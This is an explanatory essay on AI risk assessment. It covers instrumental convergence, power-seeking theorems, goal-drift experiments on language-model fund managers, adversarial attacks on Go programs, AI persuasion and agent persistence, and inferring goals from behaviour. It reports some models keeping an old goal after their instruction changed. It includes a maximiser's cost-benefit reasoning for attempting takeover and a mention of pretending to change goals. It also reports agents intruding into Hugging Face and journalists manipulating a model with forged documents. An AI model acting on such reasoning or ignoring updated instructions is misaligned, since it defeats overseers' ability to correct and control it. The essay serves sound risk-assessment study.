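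A machine built to make paperclips has to keep that goal, because it would stop making them if the goal changed. Bostrom thinks keeping the goal is more fundamental for software than survival, since a program can be deleted without setting back its goal if a copy with the same goal carries on. Copies also protect against accidental change. Suppose a stored goal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted each year. If a machine keeps three independent copies and restores any copy that disagrees with the other two, the chance that two or more are corrupted in the same year is about three in a million. The copies don't protect against a fault that affects all of them at once.

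A machine can also have good instrumental reasons to change its goal. Bostrom mentions agents that adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trust them, and agents that discard part of a goal because storing it takes too many resources. Suppose a factory's owners are 90% likely to scrap any machine that cares only about paperclips. If they spared it, it would make a million, so it can expect to make 100,000 if it keeps its goal. If it also starts to care about the owners' safety, they let it run and it makes 400,000. It should therefore change its goal, unless it could make more paperclips by pretending to.

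*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, raises a more basic objection. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic replied that people will probably build AIs that judge the future by their present values, as humans roughly do.

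Suppose the grid robot is in the farthest corner, 14 moves from the mark, beside a lever that would change its stored mark to the square it is standing on. If it scores each moment by whichever mark is stored at the time, it pulls the lever and has reached its goal, but if it scores every outcome by its present mark, it ignores the lever and drives the 14 squares. Either robot is good at finding means to ends, so Southan, Ward and Semler are right that this skill doesn't settle whether a system would keep its goal. Yudkowsky's maximiser is like the second robot, because it scores every outcome by the number of paperclips in the world, including outcomes in which its goal has changed.

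Even a machine with a modest goal could seek more resources, because resources are useful for so many things. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources to check the count. If each recount misses a mistake one time in a hundred, recounting makes the machine more certain but never completely certain. It will keep counting unless doing so has a downside or it has something better to do. Bostrom adds that a machine without easy ways to reach and use new material may not find expansion worthwhile, and that rivals may already have taken what there is.

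### One exit against three

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts part of this reasoning into mathematics. In its models, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward.

In a simple example, an agent must go left or right. Left leads to one end state, A, and right leads to a junction from which the agent can reach B, C or D. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it enters, so only that state's reward affects its long-run average reward. If we draw the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest. Going right therefore has a three in four chance of being the better choice, although nobody gave the agent a preference for having options.

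The theorem doesn't require random rewards. Suppose the rewards are 10, 7, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four states, and 10 falls on A in 6 of them and on B, C or D in the other 18. Now take any assignment in which A is best and swap A's reward with B's, which makes right best. Each assignment that favours left therefore has a different partner that favours right, so right is favoured at least as often as left, whatever the four rewards are. Turner and colleagues prove that the same reasoning works whenever the long-run outcomes available one way include a copy of those available the other way, provided the two sets don't overlap with each other or with the remaining outcomes. At least half of the reassignments then favour the larger set. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised this to at least three-quarters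 for one small environment by counting additional copies.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as roughly how well an agent starting there could do, averaged across many possible rewards. If we draw each reward at random, evenly between 0 and 1, an agent in A, which is a dead end, gets 0.5 on average, while one at the junction can choose the best of three outcomes and gets 0.75. Being switched off is like entering A, because no other outcomes can be reached from there. In Pac-Man, too, an agent that dies at once gives up thousands of other outcomes, so most ways of rewarding the game's final states make it better to stay alive.

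"Most" here refers to a count of possible rewards, but designers don't choose rewards at random. If they attach the 10 to A, the agent goes left every time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage dangerous power-seeking. The result also depends on the agent being patient, because one that cared only about its next reward would compare A with the junction and choose each in half of the cases.

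The theorem also covers only optimal policies, and no trained system acts optimally in a complicated world. Turner and Tadepalli extended it to any decision-maker that someone can redirect by changing a setting. For example, if column 1, row 1 of the grid contained a switch that turned the robot off for good, 99 of its 100 possible marks would send it somewhere else, however crude its route-finding. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, also extends the theory to learned policies. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has argued that trained policies don't optimise reward, and calls it an open question whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

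### From keeping options open to taking over

An agent can keep its options open without harming anyone. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave it more choices later. He doesn't find a bias towards the other goals on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the biases he does find only weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

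David Thorstad, another philosopher, makes a related objection to the theorems about power-seeking. He argues that they don't establish that agents would pursue something useful so far that people lose control of their future, even if agents tend to pursue it. Turner and colleagues themselves say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would take power from others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with states, which seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they also care somewhat about people abroad. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of the main existing accounts would support its conclusion about the danger from AI.

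These objections are strong against the claim that almost any intelligent machine would try to take over, but weaker for a machine known to want as many paperclips as possible, because it gives no weight to anybody's welfare and always has a use for more material. Whether it should try to take over depends on its chance of success and how much it would gain. Suppose that cooperation would bring it a billion paperclips, taking control would bring 1% more, and a failed attempt would bring none. It should try only if its chance of failure is below about 1%. If control would instead let it turn whole planets into paperclips and make a thousand times as many as cooperation would, it should try even with a two-in-a-thousand chance of success.

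An assessor needs to judge whether power would be useful to a system, how much the system could gain by overpowering people, and how likely it would be to succeed. A system has much less reason to take the risk if a few more resources would satisfy its goal.

### Fund managers under pressure

Current language models usually get their goals from written instructions, and researchers have begun to test how long the models stick to them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a fictional investment fund. Each model had a standing instruction either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. No stock served both aims. At each step, representing a quarter of a year, the model read the news and its messages, then bought and sold shares. Some messages put pressure on it to pursue the other aim, for instance by describing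 a rival fund's success, but none contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

The researchers measured drift by how far the pressure reduced the share of the budget a model invested in line with its goal. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models simply told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Adding that the assigned goal was the "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift.

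In a harder test, Arike and colleagues had the model pursue profit for a while as a means to cutting emissions later. They were looking for early signs that an instrumental goal might turn into a final one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Models drifted more often by failing to sell shares they already held than by buying the wrong ones.

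To find out why models drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with one long message that repeated a single token, and drift was mostly much lower. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. Models therefore seem to drift mainly because they continue patterns in earlier text, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

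*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted in ten runs of 30 steps each. This is encouraging, but the runs were short. If steps were independent, 300 steps without drift would still be compatible with a chance of drifting of up to about 1% per step. At that rate, fewer than one run in 20,000 would last 1,000 steps without drifting.

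The steps are probably not independent either, because what a model has just read affects what it does. Menon and colleagues gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and had it continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had kept to their goal without such a record, but drifted when given the weaker model's. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. After a 32-step version of the test with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did. Many of the others identified the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but kept the old shares. A machine that worked for years through many copies would constantly pass records between them, so one copy's drift could spread unless something checked each copy against the original goal.

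In these tests, models read their goals in a prompt, and goals built in by training might be more or less stable. It is also not always good for people when a model keeps its goal. In another test, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its standing instruction to favour low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

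## Weighing the record of machines against people

A machine with a lasting goal and good reason to seek power could still fail, because people would try to stop it. Programs have competed against people for decades, and the results can help an assessor judge how a given system might do. But a win in one contest may be weak evidence about another, so a few things are worth checking first.

If hardly anyone thinks the winning program is conscious, its win is evidence that the ability it used doesn't require consciousness. If opinion is divided, as it is about language models, the win shows that a machine has the ability, but not that a non-conscious one could have it. The setting also matters, because people fighting a machine for control of a power station could try anything they thought of, including unplugging it, which a chess player can't do. People learn from defeat, so a machine that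 wins once by surprise may lose the second time. It also matters how much people helped the machine by choosing its problem, giving it examples or correcting it along the way. Opponents could stop a machine that needs an engineer every few hours by keeping the engineer away.

### One program, three board games

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. It had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without any such records. Engineers gave it the rules of each game, and it learned by playing against itself.

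AlphaZero then played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a program already far stronger than any person. AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero needed far fewer because its neural network picked out the moves worth examining.

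*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook account, calls it surprising that one design could master chess, shogi and Go. Shogi has about 10⁷¹ possible positions and chess about 10⁴⁷, and nobody had found good rules of thumb for Go that a programmer could write down. Before that design, the strongest chess and shogi programs had relied on methods tailored to each game.

Few people think AlphaZero is conscious, so its results are good evidence that planning many moves ahead against a strong opponent doesn't require consciousness. They are weaker evidence that a system without consciousness could steer the world. AlphaZero had the rules of the game, so it never had to find out what a move would do, and nobody could change those rules halfway through.

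### Cicero at the negotiating table

The board game Diplomacy is a little closer to politics. Seven players control the European powers just before the First World War and compete for regions called supply centres. They negotiate in private before each turn, but they don't have to keep their promises. The powers are fairly evenly matched at the start, so players need allies to get ahead.

Cicero, a program from Meta, combined a language model with a planner. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) explains that Cicero inferred what the other players believed and intended from its conversations with them, then wrote messages to suit its own plans. Meta entered it anonymously in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people. According to Meta AI, it sent about 130 messages per game, scored more than twice its opponents' average, and finished in the top 10% of players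 with more than one game. Gizmodo reported that it also won a tournament with 21 participants, and that the researchers saw no messages suggesting that anyone suspected a machine.

Cicero had more human help than AlphaZero. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) notes that Cicero needed task-specific components and extensive training on games played by people.

Cicero's messages may have done little to win its games, even though its results seem to show that a program without consciousness can talk people into things. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested the messages' effect in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, running 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three able to send messages and four silent. In some games the three could write freely, in some they could only discuss moves, and in others they sent random messages from old games. The best of these arrangements gained a copy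 only 0.2 supply centres, which could easily have been chance, while playing as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8.

Messages between copies of Cicero may work differently from messages to people, so Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran two dozen games with human players. Cicero won nearly all of them, even against top players. But it lied and persuaded less than the people did, who could reliably tell which player it was. In the 2022 league, nobody had asked the players to look for a machine.

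Cicero is therefore better evidence of planning than of persuasion. It also shows that people can recognise a machine and still fail to beat it. Six players who agreed to attack Cicero together would presumably have easily beaten it, but each wanted to win alone, which is all the game rewards. People might also struggle to unite against a dangerous machine if some of them expected to profit from it.

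### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a free Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any professional. In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query that copy's neural network for its response to any position. The first attacker got KataGo to end games too early, which a simple extra rule prevented. The next induced KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and it often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

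The attacker won all 1,000 of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker still won 97.3%. At ten million positions per move, which takes a good home computer over an hour, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

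The attacker plays Go badly. Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to the project's page *Human games*. His teammate Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, learned the attacker's method by studying its games. He won 14 of 15 games, without a computer's help during play, against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on a public Go server. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top professional could expect to beat anyone.

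These results don't fit on a single scale of skill. In the rating system that chess and Go players use, winning 97.3% of games implies a lead of about 620 points. The attacker would have to be rated that far above a program that beats every professional, and the novice who beat the attacker would have to be rated higher still.

### Strength and robustness

A system is strong if it does well on average against its usual opponents, and robust if it also does well against an opponent who has looked for its weaknesses. KataGo was extremely strong but not robust.

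The grid robot shows how far the two can differ. Suppose it always corrects its column first and then its row, and keeps pushing if something blocks its way. If we put a crate on a random square other than the mark, the robot still reaches the mark from about 95% of the remaining squares on average. An opponent who knows the rule would put the crate at column 8, row 4, next to the mark. The robot then fails from 69 of the 99 free squares, because every route from row 4 or beyond passes through the crate's square. An assessor who tested the robot only with randomly placed crates would judge it very reliable.

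KataGo's developers responded to the attack by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with a ring. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But each time KataGo improved, researchers trained a new attacker that beat it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried two defences of their own. In one, a defender and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, called a vision transformer.

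| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions searched per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, to December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

All five attackers used some version of the ring. Another attacker found a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version when that version searched 512 positions per move.

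The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* reports that the attacker with a 65% win rate against the December version won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. One attacker beat the version produced by the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack they already knew took few resources, and they think that training against enough attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely.

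A dangerous machine might well have a blind spot too, but KataGo's attackers worked under unusually good conditions. They could experiment on a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its defeats, and they could lose any number of games while they learned. Even though KataGo had been public since 2019, Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. A machine that kept its program secret and corrected itself after each setback would be much harder to study.

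### Canvassers and champion debaters

Language models can do much more than play one game, but whether they are conscious is disputed, so their successes are weaker evidence of what non-conscious machines can do. This doubt does not arise under theories that rule out consciousness on ordinary chips.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison of AI and human persuasion so far. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives each group's effect compared with those chats, in points on the scale.

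| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them came back and practised against the AI that had beaten them, and they could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before this coaching to 4.1 after it. The debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

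When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a human debater, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The restriction also cut its checkable factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect dishonesty when more of the claims were false. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the volume of information it can produce, which does not obviously depend on conscious experience.

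In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, which had been 7.3 points. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

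Even a short-lived effect can matter if people are about to make a decision. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Suppose all five members of a committee oppose a proposal that needs three votes. If each has a 30% chance of supporting it after talking to a human advocate, and they decide independently, the proposal passes 16% of the time. If the AI raises each member's chance to 48%, it passes 46% of the time. Real committee members talk to one another, which could make the difference larger or smaller.

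The participants, though, were paid volunteers with no particular reason to resist the AI, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a machine. The researchers also instructed the AI to use a strategy that earlier studies had found effective. People may be more careful when they know that a machine is trying to get something from them, although Hackenburg and colleagues mention research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. People can also refuse to talk, and the experiments don't measure how well an AI would do against a friend or doctor the listener already trusts.

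### From minutes to hours

Steering against opposition takes persistence as well as skill. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a related quantity called the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. A correction in March lowered some recent figures by up to a fifth. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

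A system with a 16-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours. The system may need much less time itself, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work alone. If its chance of a fatal mistake were the same for each hour that a task takes a person, it would complete 90% of 2.4-hour tasks but only 18% of 40-hour tasks. A system that notices and repairs its mistakes could do much better on long tasks, just as the robot with slipping wheels always arrived if it checked its position. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained technical problems with a clear answer, and no opponent is trying to make the system fail.

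AI agents have a weaker record in everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers its own researchers' use of AI agents. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases. Some interventions may have been minor, so we also can't tell from this figure how many tasks would have failed without help.

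The agents are becoming more independent. Their success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, and by mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But people still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The people who stepped in were also trying to help, whereas an opponent who stepped in as often would be trying to make the agents fail.

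### Running a business for a year

Simulated businesses test persistence more directly, because an early mistake can do damage for months. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned its $500 into about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried the test ended with $844.

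Its runs varied widely. In the shortest one, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it couldn't fill the machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then sent a notice that the business was closing. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the model wrote an urgent complaint about unauthorised charges. This failure differs from the goal drift in the fund-management tests because it began with a factual error. A person would probably have waited a day and checked the deliveries again.

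Later tests are longer and harder. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 covers a full year and adds suppliers who try to take advantage of the model. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished the test with about $8,000, again starting from $500. This was a large improvement, but still far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs, the company behind the test, had estimated a good strategy could make. *AutoVend* (2026) lists newer tests in which models run an online shop or a supermarket, or compete against one another with a vending machine each.

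The suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 are language models too, so a high score doesn't show how well a system would cope with determined people. A small experiment in late 2025 offers some evidence. Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a real vending machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. The journalists persuaded it to give its goods away, partly by showing it forged documents from a supposed board of directors, and the business lost hundreds of dollars. Much more capable models have appeared since, and office workers who want free snacks are not much like an organised resistance. But the journalists adapted within days, and the model, which had no other way to check what they told it, kept believing their new stories.

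### How far the record reaches

Non-conscious programs have clearly beaten people in games with fixed rules, including one that involves negotiation. Language models now persuade strangers better than experts do, at least by text and for a while, and they complete much longer tasks than they did two years ago. It is reasonable to expect both abilities to grow.

None of this involved a system that kept bringing about some outcome for weeks or months while people who knew about it worked together to stop it. AI agents have got past real computer defences, most seriously in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But nobody had yet organised against them, and once OpenAI found out, it shut down the service it used for training and restored it only with much tighter restrictions.

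The lack of such a case is only weak evidence that machines couldn't do it, because as far as anyone knows there have been hardly any serious attempts, and systems that can work for days are very new. Before a system gets more freedom or resources, the assessor would learn more from a trial than from this record, if the trial used skilled people who know about the system, have weeks to study it, and earn a reward for stopping it.

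## Inferring the goal from outside

A trial against skilled opponents can show whether a system wins, but the opponents would have a better chance if they knew its goal. Pumo thought that a paperclip maximiser could not keep its goal secret, because any clever enough alien could deduce it once the maximiser began to consume star systems. Whether he is right depends on how an observer infers a goal from a system's movements, and on how much of its behaviour the observer must see first.

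### The Martians and the stockbroker

In the 1981 essay "True Believers", Daniel Dennett imagined Martians so intelligent that they can predict what people do by calculating the path of every particle. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they foresee each movement of his finger on the telephone dial and each vibration of his vocal cords, without any idea of what a share is. Dennett argued that they would still miss that the broker could have used other words, or asked a colleague to place the order, with the same effect on the market. These sequences of events have little in common physically, but they belong together because in each of them somebody wants the shares and believes that this is the way to buy them.

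In what Dennett called the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expect it to do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. In his example, a woman learns on the telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and asks him to buy wine on the way. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will soon stop outside with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who doesn't use the intentional stance needs an enormous calculation to make the same prediction, so the human's success looks like magic to it.

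Dennett's pattern is real in a way that the popcorn key was not, because it predicts events that nobody has seen yet. But his Martians are also a warning for Pumo, since they overlook the pattern despite being extremely clever. An observer has to think of looking for a goal. Crook argues in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that people recognise agents by cues such as a body, movement that starts by itself, and persistence over time. A program that recommends videos has few of these, although it learns quickly and pursues its target effectively, so its users may not notice that it has a target.

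### Many rewards for one behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer chooses a reward, a number that scores each situation, and a program learns to collect as much of it as possible. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes inverse reinforcement learning as the reverse problem, in which an observer starts from the behaviour and tries to extract the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for this in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and also worked out which rewards would make a given behaviour the best one.

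For the grid robot, a reward passes their test if, at every square,

value of the square the robot moves to ≥ value of any other square it could have moved to.

The value of a square is the total reward the robot would collect from there if it kept behaving as it does, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the mark gives a reward of 1 per step, all other squares give 0, and a reward shrinks by a tenth for each step it is delayed. Staying on the mark for ever is then worth 10, a square next to it is worth 9, and a square two moves away is worth 8.1. The robot always moves to the higher value, so this reward passes.

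A reward of 1 on every square also passes. Every square is then worth 10, so driving to column 8, row 3 is as good as going anywhere else. A reward of zero everywhere passes for the same reason, as Martin notes in lecture slides on the method. The test therefore can't rule out that the robot is indifferent to where it goes. One remedy in the slides is to choose the reward that makes the robot's actual moves better than the next best ones by the largest margin. That gives a sensible answer here, but the preference for a large margin comes from the observer, not the robot.

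Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change how the robot ranks its options. Other ambiguities disappear when we change the surroundings. A robot rewarded only for standing on the mark takes the same route as one rewarded more the closer it gets. If we wall the mark off completely, the first robot has no reason to move, while the second still drives as close as it can.

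### Separating goals from mistakes

These methods assume that the system chooses well. Real agents make mistakes, and an observer who doesn't know how a system plans has two unknowns to find from one set of observations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how bad this is. They describe an agent by a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward into a way of behaving. The observer sees only the result,

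*p*(*R*) = *π*,

where *π* is the agent's policy, the move it makes in each situation. For any reward at all, some planner produces the observed policy. The table gives four pairs that fit the grid robot equally well.

| What the robot wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To stand on the mark | It picks the best move |
| To keep off the mark | It picks the worst move |
| Nothing | It makes the same moves whatever it wants |
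| To make exactly the moves it makes | It picks whatever pays most at once |

Watching the robot on more boards doesn't help identify its goal, because a planner that always picks the worst move for avoiding the mark makes the same moves on every board as one that always picks the best move for reaching it.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and found that this preference doesn't solve the problem. Any description of a pair already contains the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it. A few more instructions turn that policy into a pair with an empty reward and a planner that always follows the policy. The strange pairs are therefore always close to the simplest available. Reversing both the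 reward and the planner also adds little to the program's length, because it takes little more than two minus signs.

For people, the sensible pair is probably much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of what those people wanted would have to include the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible pair is longer, and they call this a conjecture. Their result also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since somebody could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest.

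The difficulty is serious for anyone who wants a machine to learn what people want and then provide it, because a machine that inferred the reverse of their goals would do the opposite. It matters less for predicting a paperclip maximiser, because a machine that loves paperclips and plans well would fill the same planets with them as one that hates paperclips and always blunders. An observer also has to predict moves she hasn't seen, and she can't do that from a list of past moves alone. Assuming that the machine wants paperclips and is good at getting them lets her predict what it will do in new situations too.

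An observer can't settle on one reading from behaviour alone and has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The usual one is that an agent chooses better options more often than worse ones and makes its mistakes at random. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, the score for the mouse and its cheese, relies on a model of this kind. The inference goes wrong when the mistakes are systematic. Suppose someone means to go to bed at eleven, but a recommender trained to maximise viewing time keeps her up for another 20 videos. If each video she watches is three times as likely under the assumption that she prefers watching to sleeping, the 20 together give odds of about 3.5 billion to one that she does. Crook objects to a theory that infers preferences from choices in this way, because it makes everything people do without coercion satisfy their preferences by definition. To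 say that the recommender works against her, we need to know the goals she sets herself on reflection.

Other researchers have built particular biases into the model, such as giving too much weight to the immediate future. Others have learned a system's planning habits from cases where its goal is already known. An assessor could do this with the grid robot by sending it to 20 squares she chooses and recording its mistakes. She could then allow for the same mistakes when trying to find a mark she doesn't know. This works only if the robot plans as carefully for her squares as for its own.

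### An agent or a device

Sometimes the observer's mistake is to look for a goal where a mechanical rule would do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links what it senses to what it does, and an agent by what it tries to maximise. If the observer starts with even odds,

probability that it is an agent = *G* / (*G* + *D*),

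where *G* is the probability that all the goal-based descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and *D* is the same for the mechanical ones.

Three of Dennett's examples illustrate the idea. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves only reacts to the current board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of all its internal numbers.

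Orseau and colleagues then moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The mechanical rules could depend only on the triangle's last move and on what was directly in front of it. In the goal-based descriptions, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. The odds below are calculated from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
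|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to a balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule is unlikely to get there even slowly. The last row shows a weakness of the method. Odds of 12 to 1 mean only that the device was the better of two bad descriptions of the random path. Giving each of the four moves an equal chance at every step would have predicted that path about 20 times better than the mechanical descriptions did.

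The result also depends on which descriptions the observer allows. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and turned towards another before it arrived. When Orseau and colleagues allowed only one goal for the whole run, the comparison strongly favoured the mechanical description. When they allowed an occasional change of goal, it favoured the goal-based one by an even larger margin. An observer has to limit the number of changes, because a description that allowed a new goal at every step would fit any path. She also has to limit the length of the mechanical rules, because a long enough rule could contain a complete planner and its goal, which would make the distinction between the two kinds of description pointless.

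### Three moves and odds of 512 to 1

An observer with a list of possible goals can update the odds of each one after every move she sees. Ramachandran and Amir did this for inverse reinforcement learning, combining prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability for each possible reward instead of a single answer.

Suppose the grid robot starts at column 1, row 6, and the observer thinks it is equally likely to be heading for column 8, row 3 or column 8, row 9. The robot always moves to the correct column before changing rows. Its first seven moves are to the right whichever goal it has, so after watching them she still thinks the two goals are equally likely.

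The paths separate at column 8, row 6. Suppose she assumes that the robot gives the best of its five commands two-thirds of the time, and each of the other four one-twelfth of the time. A move towards row 3 is eight times as likely if the goal is row 3 as it is if the goal is row 9. Three such moves multiply the odds in favour of row 3 by 8 × 8 × 8, or 512. If she had started out thinking row 9 was a thousand times as likely as row 3, she would still favour row 9 by about two to one.

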